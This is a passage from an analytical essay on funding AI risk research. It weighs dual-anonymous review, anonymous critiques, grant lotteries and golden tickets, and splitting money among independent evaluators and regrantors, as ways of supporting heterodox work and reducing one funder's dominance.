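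The two systems agreed on only 40% of the top submissions, largely because individual reviewers disagreed so much. Pleskac called this variation "by far the biggest effect we measured" in UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025). The working-paper version also raises the difficulty that reviewers who can't see names can't make allowances for under-represented groups. A funder that wanted to bring in people from outside its usual network would have the same problem.

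An experiment at the Dutch Research Council suggests that reviewers may have little left to judge once an applicant's name and CV are hidden, although the experiment hid neither. *Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions?* (Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2024) covers 182 social science and humanities applications for €800,000 awards. The council recruited 41 extra panelists whose scores would not count. About half saw each applicant's CV and full proposal, and the rest saw the CV and a one-paragraph summary.

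Panelists who had the full proposal agreed with the regular panel about which of two applications was better 59% of the time, compared with 55% for those who had only the summary. The difference could easily be due to chance, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. Even when both panelists had read the full texts, they agreed on which research plan was better only 53% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. They agreed somewhat more about CVs. Hiding the CV would therefore leave reviewers with the part of the application on which they agree least. That disagreement might sometimes help an unusual proposal win, but its author couldn't count on it.

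### The thesis stays visible

These trials measured bias by race, sex, seniority and prestige. None tested whether reviewers accept unorthodox ideas more readily when they don't know who proposed them.

Two older experiments on journal reviewers did vary the ideas. Michael Mahoney gave 75 reviewers manuscripts that described the same procedures but reported different results. The reviewers were strongly biased against results that contradicted their own theories, according to *An interview with Irismar Reis de Oliveira*. In the other experiment, described in *Are reviewers biased against unconventional therapies?*, Edzard Ernst and colleagues wrote two versions of a short report on treating obesity, identical except that one described a conventional treatment and the other an unconventional one. Reviewers preferred the conventional version, though the researchers thought the bias was probably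 too small to keep good unconventional work out of the journals.

The versions in each experiment differed only in content, so hiding the authors' names could not have removed the bias. Williams reports in *Study Finds No Race or Gender Bias in Grant Peer Review* that researchers who changed only the names on real grant proposals found no meaningful difference by race or gender. The settings are too different for a close comparison, but reviewers who aren't swayed by names may still judge ideas unfairly.

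A direct test of the effect of anonymity would give grant reviewers matched orthodox and heterodox proposals, with names on half of each. Nobody appears to have done this. The Villum Experiment, a Danish programme for unconventional ideas, hides applicants' names but also gives reviewers golden tickets, which let a reviewer choose a proposal for funding even if the other reviewers disagree, so its results can't isolate the effect of anonymity.

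In a small field, the thesis may also reveal the author. The NIH reviewers recognised more than a fifth of applicants in a discipline with tens of thousands of scientists. A proposal on how governments could enforce a halt to AI development might have only a dozen plausible authors, and a reviewer who follows the subject could probably narrow them down from its argument and citations.

Dual-anonymous review does less to protect heterodox research than to protect applicants whose unpopular opinions have nothing to do with their proposals. Suppose a researcher publishes a harsh essay about Coefficient Giving and a year later applies for money to test AI systems for dangerous abilities. Reviewers who don't know the applicant's name can't hold the essay against them.

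### Why grantmakers want to know the applicant

None of the large AI risk funders appears to use dual-anonymous review for its grants. Coefficient's usual process makes it impossible, because staff seek out the candidates. Manifund's regrantors are free to back people they already know. Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest kept the judges anonymous rather than the entrants, which may have protected the judges from pressure but did not help the entrants.

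Grantmakers have reasonable grounds for wanting to know who is applying. A donor who gives general support has to judge the people who will decide how to spend it. A new group may have little to show except its founders' records. Plans go out of date quickly because AI systems change within months, and a donor may care more about how a team responds than about its original proposal. Some research on dangerous technologies also requires people who can be trusted with sensitive findings.

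These reasons apply less to a single project with a fixed question. For such grants, an AI risk funder could copy the Hubble process. Reviewers would rank short anonymous proposals, and staff would then check whether the leading applicants could do the work. This would suit open calls. The funder would have to limit the second stage to checking competence, because otherwise staff could bring back the preferences about applicants that anonymity had kept out of the first stage.

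### "Doing EA Better"

In January 2023 about ten members of the effective altruism movement anonymously posted "Doing EA Better", a critique of more than 20,000 words, on the movement's online forum. Most of them worked on existential risk. They wrote that criticising the movement openly could damage their careers, shut them out of its events and prevent them from getting future funding.

The group distinguished "shallow" critiques from "deep" ones. A shallow critique proposes a technical correction in the movement's own language, and they thought the movement handled these very well. A deep critique says that something fundamental is wrong, or challenges powerful people. They believed funders were sincere when they said critics could apply without fear, but they didn't trust the promise to hold. Grantmakers seemed to them to have similar backgrounds and opinions, and major donors and leading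 scholars had close social ties. They also pointed to the essay on conflicts of interest that won nothing in the 2022 criticism contest. Its author had used a pseudonym, fearing for their career.

The critique drew a long discussion. Some readers admired it and regretted that the contributors felt they had to stay anonymous. Others thought it tried to cover too much and that its proposals conflicted with each other. One pointed out that an organisation that hired many outside experts and then let its staff run it democratically might soon stop being an effective altruist organisation. Another saw the proposals as a plan for a different movement.

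Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who had previously made grants for one of the movement's funds, wrote one of the most critical replies. He had thought about such arguments for years and found them weak, and he expected few of the changes to happen because those who could make them didn't want to. He thought the contributors had not dealt with the main difficulty, which is that giving power to people who disagree with you may reduce groupthink, but they may then spend your money on things you consider mistakes. He wrote that giving half of Open Philanthropy's budget to a randomly chosen Frenchman would probably reduce groupthink too. Other readers answered that if leaders had already considered these arguments, they should publish their reasons so that critics could address them.

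Those objections would have been just as strong against a signed critique. Anonymity did more damage to the contributors' testimony. They wrote that they had heard of superiors censoring people who criticised prominent figures, but gave no names or dates. Readers couldn't tell how many cases there were, or whether several contributors had heard about the same one. They also couldn't tell whether a contributor had a personal grievance, such as a rejected application.

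Readers could judge other parts of the critique without having to trust the contributors. The contributors noted, for example, that the Long-Term Future Fund's public conflict-of-interest statements in 2019 had disclosed several grants to grantmakers' housemates and personal friends. Anonymity does little damage to critics' credibility when they make an argument or cite a public record, but it does a great deal when they ask readers to believe something that only they have seen.

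Anonymity also made follow-up harder. The contributors provided an email address and wanted to develop their ideas further. They had worked unpaid, and most were living on insecure grants or on savings while they applied for funding. A donor who liked the critique could not have hired them without learning who they were, which they were trying to avoid. Cremer and Kemp signed *Democratising Risk*, so outsiders could later check whether the two had lost funding, but nobody outside the group can check this for the ten unnamed contributors.

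### Asking grantees in confidence

An independent organisation can collect anonymous testimony and still confirm where it came from. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, an American nonprofit, surveys foundations' grantees confidentially and shows each foundation how its ratings compare with other foundations'. Some foundations, including Hewlett, publish their results, but no large AI risk funder appears to do so.

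Such a survey would correct two weaknesses of "Doing EA Better", because the organisation running it knows that the respondents are grantees and can count how many share a complaint. Egeland and Pelopidas did something similar in their interviews with nuclear policy analysts. But a grantee survey leaves out rejected applicants and people who never applied, who may have the most to say about exclusion. Its usual questions, about how clearly and promptly a foundation communicates, also reveal little about which ideas grantees have dropped.

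Anonymity is also harder to protect in small groups. If a funder supports only one group working on digital minds, any comment about digital minds identifies that group. Survey researchers have a partial solution called randomised response. Each respondent secretly tosses a coin, says yes if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. A yes to the question "Have you dropped a project because you thought this funder would dislike it?" then doesn't prove that the respondent has dropped one. If 60 out of 100 people say yes, about 50 of those answers come from the coin. The other 10 come from the 50 or so people who told the truth, so the best estimate is that 20% have dropped a project.

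This protection makes the estimate much less precise. With 100 respondents, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 39%. The method would work better in a survey of the whole field than of a single funder's grantees, and a joint survey could also include people the funders had turned down.

### After the first grant

Dual-anonymous review is the only one of these forms of anonymity that can lead directly to a salary. Anonymous essays and survey responses are unpaid, whereas a successful applicant under dual-anonymous review receives an ordinary grant, which may last for years.

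Dual-anonymous review leaves the funder in charge, since the funder still chooses the reviewers and the question. But it can change who gets grants, and the Beckman awards did shift towards less prestigious universities. Anonymous criticism has an effect only if the funder chooses to act on it. Coefficient could make that more likely by promising, before an independent survey begins, to publish the results and respond to them.

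Anonymity protects researchers least when their work reaches an unwelcome conclusion. The funder learns a successful applicant's name when it makes the grant, and the findings are normally published under that name. A grantee who applies for renewal can hide their name from a new panel of reviewers, but the proposal has to describe the work the last grant paid for, which can identify them.

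## Lotteries and golden tickets

A panel that doesn't know who wrote a proposal can still turn it down for its thesis. Lotteries and golden tickets change how a funder turns reviewers' opinions into a decision. In a partial lottery, the funder draws lots among the proposals that pass a quality check. A golden ticket lets one reviewer fund a proposal whatever the rest of the panel thinks.

### How an average buries a divisive proposal

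Many funders average the reviewers' scores and work down the list until the money runs out. Suppose four reviewers give one proposal 10, 10, 3 and 3 out of 10, and all four give another proposal 7. The first averages 6.5 and ranks below the second, even though two reviewers gave it full marks. A 3 counts the same whether the reviewer found a fatal mistake or rejects the premise. Heterodox proposals are likely to get more low scores from reviewers who reject the premise.

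The result also depends on who is on the panel. If half of all possible reviewers would give the first proposal a 10 and the other half a 3, it wins only when at least three of the four panelists give it a 10, which happens in 5 of 16 panels, or 31%.

Avin (2018), in *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds*, describes how Nicholas Graves and colleagues measured this kind of luck. They took 2,705 proposals to Australia's medical research council and repeatedly redrew each proposal's scores at random from those its reviewers had given. About 9% won funding every time, 61% never did, and 29% sometimes did. Graves and colleagues suggested that panels could pick out the clear successes and failures, then draw lots for the rest. Avin argues that a panel's discussion of these middling proposals already resembles a random number generator, but costs far more. Applicants spent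 an estimated 550 working years on their proposals for one round in 2012.

Panels also mark down highly novel proposals. Boudreau and colleagues (2016) had an independent expert assign keywords to research proposals, then measured what share were new to the literature. According to Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, scores were highest when about half the keywords were new and fell steeply above 70%. Reviewers disagreed about unfamiliar proposals roughly as much as about others, but scored them lower overall.

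That makes both remedies look weaker. A golden ticket rescues a proposal that divides the panel, but a proposal that every reviewer marks down has no reviewer to champion it, and it may also fail the quality check before a lottery. But new keywords are an imperfect guide to dissent. A proposal to show that transformative AI is decades away could contradict a funder's premises using only familiar terms.

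### Avin's landscape of projects

Avin, a philosopher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, simulated a field in which one central funder chooses the projects. The model is a grid on which each square is a possible project. Similar projects are close together, and the height of a square is the value of what the project would discover. The computer scatters one hill at random for every 100 squares and places one scientist for every 200. Grants last two to seven years. Each simulated year has four steps.

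1. Scientists whose grants have ended add the height of their square to the field's total.
2. They apply for a new grant to work on the highest neighbouring square.
3. Newcomers apply with projects on random squares.
4. The funder makes as many new grants as have just ended, which gives applicants roughly a one in five chance. Those who fail leave the field.

In Avin's simulation, the funder can judge only projects within two squares of something scientists have already tried. Avin based this limit partly on the results of Boudreau and colleagues, which suggested that reviewers would find a proposal three squares away too novel to fund. The simulation compares five ways of choosing which projects to fund.

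| Rule | Who gets the grants |
|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | Applicants on the highest squares anywhere |
| Peer review | Applicants on the highest squares the funder can see |
| Lottery | Applicants drawn at random |
| Old hands | The original scientists, with no newcomers |
| Triage | Half by peer review, half by lot among applicants the funder can't see |

The landscape changes as scientists work. When a project is finished, its square drops to zero, because making the same discovery twice adds little. A major discovery also lowers the squares around it and raises a new hill at a random place.

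After 50 simulated years on grids of at least 100 by 100 squares, the lottery had produced much more than peer review. When the simulation included all the changes to the landscape, the lottery and triage did about as well as perfect foresight, probably because even complete knowledge of today's landscape goes out of date. The lottery's advantage disappeared on a small grid. In *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour*, a shorter version of the model, the lottery did slightly worse than peer review on 50 by 50 squares because it ignored useful information about past successes.

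Under peer review, scientists in the model crowd onto hills the funder already knows about and use them up. New hills mostly appear where the funder can't see them, and more remain undiscovered on larger grids. A lottery wastes many grants on flat ground but puts some newcomers on unknown hills. The lottery beat peer review when the funder could see two or three squares ahead, and triage still beat it at four or five.

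In this model, the lottery keeps unusual work going by constantly replacing the people who do it. This turnover benefits the field but harms individual scientists. With a one in five chance each time, a scientist has only a 4% chance of winning two renewals in a row.

### A lottery or a small income for everyone

Sakamoto (2023), in *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?*, objects that Avin's result depends on unrealistic assumptions about newcomers. In Avin's model, scientists leave as soon as they lose a grant, and their replacements start on random squares with fresh ideas. Real newcomers mostly train in existing laboratories and start close to their teachers.

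In Sakamoto's model, scientists leave only after two rounds without doing any research, and some newcomers start where an existing scientist already works. Part of the budget goes to the quarter of scientists with the best recent results. The rest either goes to a quarter chosen by lottery or is split equally among everyone. The lottery and equal funding did about equally well when more than about 20% of newcomers came from other fields, but equal funding was clearly better when fewer did.

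Equal funding works better than the lottery because it gives scientists with unpopular ideas more time. If *z* is the chance that a scientist does no research in a given round, a scientist who never wins competitive money lasts (1 + *z*)/*z*² rounds on average. With 40% of the budget set aside and Sakamoto's standard settings, *z* is 0.75 under the lottery and 0.37 under equal funding, so that scientist would last about 3 rounds under the lottery and 10 under equal funding.

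This matters for AI risk research if most newcomers arrive through training programmes that the dominant funder pays for, since they would start with views close to the funder's. But equal funding would be hard to organise, because the funder would need a list of who counts as a researcher. A field of small nonprofits and independent writers has no such list, unlike a university. Sakamoto also concedes that a very small share may not be enough to do any research.

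Avin warns that the lottery results don't extend to funders who fund people rather than projects. Coefficient Giving often funds people this way when it gives general support, so neither model describes its usual grants well.

Economists also worry that lotteries attract weak applications. Applying takes a lot of work, so people with weak projects often don't bother if they expect reviewers to spot the weakness. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) explains that more of them apply when the decision depends more on luck. It argues that a lottery can save reviewing costs but may not encourage anyone to write a better proposal.

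### What changed when funders drew lots

New Zealand's Health Research Council introduced a lottery for its Explorer Grants in 2013, open only to proposals that passed a quality check. The lottery doesn't seem to have saved applicants much work. Sakamoto notes that a later survey found they spent as long on their proposals as before. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany has drawn lots for some of its "Experiment!" grants and has also used golden tickets.

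In 2022 the British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, began a trial of awarding small grants by lottery among proposals that met a quality threshold. *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change ...* (Thomas, Barnett and Emond, 2025) used the academy's fellowship schemes as a comparison and found that about 500 more people applied each year. Numbers rose at both the older research universities and others, and they rose disproportionately among Asian and British Asian applicants. The study did not examine whether the winning projects were more unusual. Unless the budget grows too, the extra applicants also reduce everyone's chances of winning a grant.

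The Austrian Science Fund's (FWF) 1000 Ideas programme provides better evidence about the work itself. It offers €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years. The FWF's scientific board screens anonymous proposals for plausibility, an international jury picks those worth funding, and the FWF draws the winners from those at random. Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF’s 1000 Ideas program*, found that under the lottery, applicants' past citations had less influence on who won, while signs of novelty in their earlier publications, such as unusual combinations of fields, had more influence. Winners' work also became more novel after the award, compared with that of unsuccessful applicants.

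A fair draw can help unusual researchers only by sparing them a final ranking in which they might have come last. The measures of novelty are also a poor guide to dissent, because a researcher can combine distant fields without contradicting anyone.

In Vingre's *Funding high-risk research*, about a quarter of the winners reported that their projects had failed to meet their original aims, as a programme for risky ideas should expect. Winners also reported €47.5 million in follow-on grants, nearly three times the programme's €16.3 million cost, though some would presumably have won other funding anyway.

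### Better odds for the well published

A lottery can favor researchers with stronger publication records. Sorzano and Pueche-Granados (2026), in *Research Funding as a Decision Problem Under Heavy-Tailed Uncertainty*, propose a biased lottery in which each researcher gets a score *s* between 0 and 1. The score is the average of their ranks within their institute by number of papers, citations per paper, and citations of their most cited paper. The chance of winning is proportional to e^(*ks*), where *k* sets how much the record counts. If *k* is 0, everyone has the same chance. If *k* is 1, a researcher with a score of 0.9 has about 2.2 times the chance of one with 0.1, and if *k* is 5, about 55 times.

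Sorzano and Pueche-Granados tested the idea on the records of about 4,400 researchers. They looked for the settings that would have sent the most money to the people who performed best over the following five years. Those settings funded just five people. They conclude that a funder that wants variety must make it an explicit goal, because maximising impact won't produce it.

The extreme result comes partly from their measure of success, which treats a star researcher's last euro of funding as no less useful than the first. Mongeon and colleagues' findings suggest that returns do diminish, at least in health and social science. The bigger problem for heterodox researchers is the score itself. The biased lottery builds past citations into the odds, which disadvantages anyone whose field has ignored their work, whereas the Austrian draw made those citations count for less.

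### The Villum Experiment

The Villum Experiment, which the Villum Foundation started in 2017, covers the technical and natural sciences. According to *Villum Experiment selection process* (Villum Foundation, 2025), the foundation hides applicants' names and CVs and gives each panel member one "decisive vote", its name for a golden ticket. It "strives to grant all" applications that receive one. Three of the 21 panel members independently rate each application on its originality, possible impact and fit with the programme. The foundation then ranks the applications and checks whether the leading applicants have the necessary expertise. In earlier rounds, everyone the panel had put forward passed this check.

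Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment* describes an earlier round in which 51 of 305 applications (17%) won grants. In 2025, so many people wanted to apply that the foundation held a lottery before the review. It drew 350 of 1,207 expressions of interest and let only those researchers apply. It again made 51 grants, most of them worth DKK 2.5 million (about €335,000), so 4% of those who had hoped to apply were funded. The lottery saved work for reviewers and applicants, but it eliminated 71% of the ideas before the panel could read them, including any that a reviewer might have used a golden ticket on.

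If all 350 people applied, each panel member read about 50 applications and could champion one. The 21 tickets could have decided at most 41% of the grants.

Evaluations of the programme have mostly examined other features. *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review* (Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider, 2025) analysed 2,041 applications from 2017 to 2021 and found a small gender gap in success rates, which disappeared after accounting for discipline and experience. *Fun and less fun funding* (Kjær and Høg, 2023) drew on interviews with 24 grantees, who found the conditions less intrusive than those of ordinary grants and more fun to work under. All 24 had won money, and the foundation paid for the wider study that included the interviews.

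So few projects win only because of a golden ticket that it will take years to find out whether the tickets work, as Feliciani (2026) notes in *Wildcard in the review panel*. Reviewers who use the ticket before they know their colleagues' scores, as Villum's do, may waste it on a proposal that would have won anyway. Reviewers who wait until after a discussion can avoid this, but may lose their nerve if they hear that everyone else dislikes the project. For heterodox work, some wasted tickets are probably better than timid reviewers, especially if the reviewers hope for grants from the same funder. Villum reduces the pressure to conform by choosing panel members with no connection to Danish research.

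### Checking the quality of AI risk proposals

A lottery for AI risk grants would need a quality check, or it would fund anything people submitted. Reviewers could check only whether the question is clear, whether the method could answer it, and whether the applicants could do the work within the budget. A study of how governments might verify a halt to AI development could pass, and so could a study of why AI's effects may take decades. Both would be less likely to pass if reviewers also considered whether the project would matter within the next few years or fit the funder's strategy.

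A biased check before the draw can cancel most of the benefit of a fair draw. Suppose 80 orthodox and 20 heterodox proposals compete for 20 grants. If the check passes 80% of each group, heterodox proposals win 4 grants on average. If it passes 80% of the orthodox proposals but only 25% of the heterodox ones, 5 of the 69 proposals in the draw are heterodox, and they win 1.4 grants on average.

Who sets the check and who applies it therefore matters a great deal. The funder's staff know the subject but are likely to share its premises. Vingre and colleagues criticised the Austrian fund for involving its own board members in the first screening, which partly weakened the process's anonymity. An AI risk funder could choose readers from different camps, such as a sceptic of fast AI progress, a supporter of halting AI development and a safety researcher at an AI company.

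Those readers could apply the idea of a golden ticket to the check itself, passing any proposal that at least one of them thinks competent. If each of the three readers has an independent 25% chance of passing a sound heterodox proposal, it gets through 58% of the time, compared with 16% if two have to agree. Incompetent proposals would also get through more often, 27% of the time instead of 3% if each reader has a 10% chance of wrongly passing one. That may be acceptable when a poor project only wastes a small grant.

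### Projects that could do harm

Some projects in this field could do harm. A safety experiment might show other people how to give an AI system a dangerous ability, and a clumsy campaign might turn politicians against regulation for years. In Avin's and Sakamoto's models, the worst squares on the grids are worth almost nothing, so a bad choice wastes only the resources spent on it. The models therefore give much weaker support for random or equal funding where projects can do harm.

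Golden tickets are more likely than an ordinary panel vote to fund a harmful project. Reviewers who scored a proposal low may have seen a danger that its admirers missed, and a ticket lets one reviewer overrule them. Dividing money among independent donors creates a similar problem, because any one of them can fund a harmful project.

A separate check for harm would help. A reviewer could block a proposal by describing a specific danger, such as publishing instructions for a weapon, if someone outside the panel found the objection sound. The rule would have to be narrow, because people who disagree about AI risk strategy often think their opponents' work does harm. Some supporters of a halt object to safety research at AI companies on these grounds, and a funder that works with the companies may think public attacks on them destroy useful cooperation. If either complaint counted as harm,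 the check would exclude work the lottery was meant to protect.

A funder could choose among forecasts, historical studies and critiques of strategy by lottery with little risk, because such work seldom reveals anything dangerous. Experiments that give AI systems new abilities need the closer review that a lottery is designed to avoid.

### The chance of a second grant

A grant won through a lottery or golden ticket can pay a researcher's salary for a year or two, which few prizes for criticism could do. When the money runs out, the researcher has to compete again. At the 17% success rate of Villum's earlier round, the chance of winning the next two grants is about 3%. Many Austrian winners moved on to larger funders, but in AI risk the obvious larger funder is often the one whose premises the dissenter disputes.

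A lottery takes the final choice away from the funder, and a golden ticket gives it to a single reviewer. The funder still decides who can apply and who judges the applications, and at Villum the board makes the formal decision. Coefficient would struggle to recruit a panel of outsiders like Villum's, because so many experts on AI risk have received its money or hope to.

Unlike prizes and anonymous essays, lotteries and golden tickets can change who gets a grant without first changing the funder's mind. They also needn't cost much. If Coefficient gives $1 billion to AI work in 2026, 1% of it would pay for 50 grants of $200,000. But a funder could run such a scheme for years without changing how it spends the other 99%.

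When grants are awarded by lottery, funders can't punish or reward researchers for what their last project found, as long as the people who run the quality check ignore those findings too. A dissenter whose first grant produced strong evidence against the funder's strategy would go back into the draw with the same odds as everyone else.

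## Dividing the money among independent deciders

A lottery can give a dissenter one grant, but the next application often goes back to the same funder. Letting more people decide would reduce that funder's control. One donor can divide a budget among several people who choose grants separately, or several donors can each spend their own money. Either arrangement gives an unusual project more chances to be funded. But if all the money comes from one donor, every decider loses it when that donor leaves.

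### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process lets several evaluators direct shares of Jaan Tallinn's money. For each applicant, an evaluator estimates how much good the next dollar would do and how quickly that value falls as the applicant receives more. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who first served as an evaluator in 2021, evaluators that year chose the value of the first dollar, the sum beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve between them, which was a straight line by default. With a straight line, if the first dollar is worth *v* and the applicant can use at most *C* dollars, then after *x* dollars the next one is worth *v*(1 − *x*/*C*).

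The algorithm then spends from each evaluator's share in turn, $1,000 at a time in 2021. The money goes to whichever applicant that evaluator values most, given what each applicant has already received from everyone.

Suppose three evaluators control $60,000 each and the algorithm spends $20,000 a turn. The table shows how much each evaluator values an applicant's first $20,000. Each $20,000 an applicant receives, from anyone, lowers the value of the next $20,000 by one point for all three evaluators.

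| Applicant | Ana | Ben | Cal | Final grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory | 6 | 8 | 9 | $80,000 |
| Training course | 4 | 7 | 6 | $40,000 |
| Heterodox study | 7 | 0 | 0 | $60,000 |

Ana gives to the study on all three turns. Ben gives once to the laboratory and then twice to the course, because the laboratory has received $40,000 by his second turn. Cal gives to the laboratory every time. The study gets $60,000 even though two of the three evaluators think it is worthless. If they had pooled the $180,000 and allocated it according to their average scores, the study would have received nothing.

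The formula also favours applicants who ask for a lot. An evaluator stops giving when the next dollar is worth no more than *m*, its value in the best alternative use, at *x* = *C*(1 − *m*/*v*). An applicant whose first dollar is worth twice *m* therefore gets half of what it can plausibly claim to be able to use. At that value, a lone researcher who needs $100,000 gets $50,000, and an organisation with plans for $400,000 gets $200,000. Evaluators can correct for this by changing the curve, but Mowshowitz thought they had not corrected enough in 2021.

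### What Tallinn can still change

Tallinn chooses the evaluators and sets their shares by entering his own curves for the value of deferring to each one. In the example, he could cut Ana's share to $20,000 and give Ben and Cal $80,000 each. The study would then get $20,000 without Tallinn ever having voted against it.

In 2025 the shares were very unequal. Twelve evaluators worked in three groups, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected the two smaller groups, the Freedom and Fairness tracks, to recommend $2 million to $4 million each. The three Freedom evaluators directed $14.0 million, 41% of the total, and the three Fairness evaluators directed $1.8 million, or 5%. Tallinn's trust in the evaluators probably explains much of the gap, though the Fairness group may also have found fewer applicants worth funding.

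The evaluators have no veto over one another. Two of them publicly disowned the 2025 recommendation for Ovelle Bio, a fertility company, but the recommendation still came to $667,000. Tallinn can adjust or ignore the final amounts. In the second half of 2023, the process recommended $223,000 for Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), Tallinn had already decided on his own to give it $1 million.

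### Which dissenters the money reached

MIRI, which wants governments to halt AI development, is the clearest case of a few enthusiasts getting a dissenter funded. The Freedom track accounted for 97% of the $1.6 million recommended for MIRI in 2025. The fund's simulated evaluator, which averages everyone's curves, allocated MIRI nothing, but possibly only because the Freedom track had already covered what MIRI needed. An ordinary panel might therefore still have funded it. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, was an evaluator on the Main track, so a prominent dissenter also helped decide where other money went.

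Smaller campaigns for a halt received much less. In 2023 Tallinn funded grants of $20,000 to PauseAI and of $30,000 and $88,900 to two other projects for a moratorium on AI development. All three came through Lightspeed Grants, a parallel scheme that Habryka's organisation had developed. Together they made up 1.4% of the $9.6 million Lightspeed recommended. A project on AI safety litigation received more, at $404,200.

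The Fairness track supported work further from the field's usual concerns. In 2025 its evaluators alone recommended $195,000 for the AI & Democracy Foundation and $170,000 for a Cornell University laboratory on responsible AI. These sums included early grants of $110,000 and $40,000, which are all the two groups would have received without the Fairness track's recommendations.

Separate votes achieve less when the voters think alike. Mowshowitz, who is not an effective altruist, found that most of the 2021 evaluators reasoned much as effective altruists do, whether or not they called themselves that. Most of that round's $9.6 million went to organisations openly connected with the movement, although Tallinn's fund did not require this.

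Evaluators also have very little time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, reports that the fund's 2026 round had more than 200 applications even after an earlier filter. Evaluators were supposed to spend about 30 hours on the round, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz spent more than that, sometimes several times more, and still felt short of time. A familiar organisation can make its case in nine minutes more easily than someone whose premises the evaluator has never considered.

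### Small budgets for many regrantors

Manifund's regranting divides control of the money further, because each regrantor can make a grant without anyone else's agreement. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants made by its regrantors between April 2025 and June 2026, totaling $2.0 million. The average grant was about $13,700, roughly nine weeks' pay for someone who earns $80,000 a year.

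The best evidence that regranting can help an unpopular subject is a $7,200 grant from October 2023. Robert Long was looking for work and unsure whether to ask AI companies to let him study possible consciousness in their systems. The regrantor Joel Becker paid for five weeks of his time. Long founded Eleos AI a year later, and it has since raised more than $2 million from Macroscopic, Longview and others, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*. Eleos was getting started while Good Ventures would not fund work on digital minds. Long called the grant "absolutely clutch", though he might have found another way to pursue this work without it.

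Most of the money went to projects that suit more established tastes. Forethought, a group that studies how to handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, received $365,000 from five regrantors, 18% of the total. Habryka's Lightcone received $135,000 from four, one of whom said it "tends to have a harder time getting funding from the usual suspects". Four efforts to influence the public or governments received $27,000 in total: a campaign for an AI treaty between the United States and China, a new nonprofit called Evitable, a documentary, and news videos about the threat of extinction.

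Manifund's favourite measure of success could encourage regrantors to copy the dominant funder. In 2023 four regrantors gave $143,000 to start the research group Timaeus, which later merged into an organisation that won $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund calculates that if the grants had bought shares, its stake "would have grown 53x". That is good evidence that regrantors can spot promising work early. But a regrantor judged this way does best by guessing what Coefficient will fund three years later, and a project that Coefficient will never fund counts as a failure however good it is.

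Donors and Manifund also choose who gets a budget, which Manifund calls the most important choice they make. Many of the 2025 regrantors had earlier received grants through the same programme. Because Manifund publishes each regrantor's name and reasons, a large donor can see which regrantors fund its harsh critics and why.

### Lightcone Commons

Habryka's new platform, described in *Lightcone Commons* (2026), combines the two arrangements, with several donors and several evaluators. Each donor ranks projects, or evaluators to defer to, and sets the most they would give to each. When two donors want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose Tallinn, with $10 million, would give a project up to $150,000, and Moskovitz, with $5 million, would give it up to $100,000. They share the first $100,000 two to one, and Tallinn pays the other $50,000 alone.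 If Moskovitz drops the project, the software moves his share to Tallinn, who then has slightly less for his lowest-ranked choices.

No donor or evaluator can block a grant that another wants to make. A donor can leave at any time before everyone approves a final list at the end of the round. Donors then have two months to pay. If a donor doesn't pay, Habryka bars them from all later rounds.

The tentative commitments for the first round came to about $24.3 million, with the largest shares from Tallinn (41%) and Moskovitz (21%). This gives a Herfindahl index of about 2,470, equivalent to four equal donors and much less concentrated than the field as a whole. But Tallinn promised his money only if others gave $10 million. Without Moskovitz, the other donors had offered about $9.3 million, so if he had withdrawn, Tallinn could have withdrawn too unless someone filled the gap. Two of the other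 donors, the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, are run by the same person.

Habryka has a good deal of influence over what the donors see. He selects the evaluators, except any that donors bring, and his staff give each application several ratings of one to five stars before the evaluators read it. The first evaluators included Soares and Yudkowsky, so supporters of a halt were well represented, but there was no prominent sceptic of AI risk. Evaluators also earn 2% of the money they direct, so someone trusted with $3 million would make $60,000. This gives them a reason to recommend what donors already want.

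### Would two Coefficient Givings be better than one?

Jack Lewars, who advises major donors, argued in 2026 that two organisations the size of Coefficient Giving would be better than one twice as big. On the expected figures for 2026, doubling Coefficient would raise the index for AI risk funding to about 5,430, equivalent to 1.8 equal funders. Adding a second Coefficient would provide the same amount of money but lower the index to about 2,840, or 3.5 equal funders.

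Beyond the arithmetic, Lewars argued that a grantee's survival can depend on one programme officer's uncertain judgement, and that a scandal or a fall in one fortune can hurt a whole field. He added that a second funder could support work that the first had narrowly rejected. He had also sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" This is first-hand testimony about self-censorship, though he didn't say how often it happened or whether any of those organisations worked on AI.

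Lewars also acknowledged that new foundations might poach experienced grantmakers from old ones, hire people with the same opinions, and make worse grants for some years. Two funders might also pay for the same thing by accident. He thought the diversity was worth these drawbacks, and that plenty of capable people could be found outside effective altruism.

Lewars would benefit if donors agreed with him, because he runs an advisory business, Ultra Philanthropy, and a global health fund that gives away about $3 million a year. He disclosed this and told readers to discount his argument accordingly.

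### The second donor that vanished

AI risk research briefly had a second very large donor. The Future Fund began giving away FTX's money early in 2022 and had shut down by the end of November. Some grantees never received money they had been promised, and the bankrupt company's lawyers later tried to recover some of what others had already spent. A court convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud.

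The fund had made other efforts to find donors seem less urgent. Moskovitz wrote in 2024 that he had never considered two donors enough but had seen FTX as "momentum", a sign that more would follow. Having a second donor also didn't protect the first one's reputation. Moskovitz found that outsiders treated him as just another follower of Bankman-Fried's worldview.

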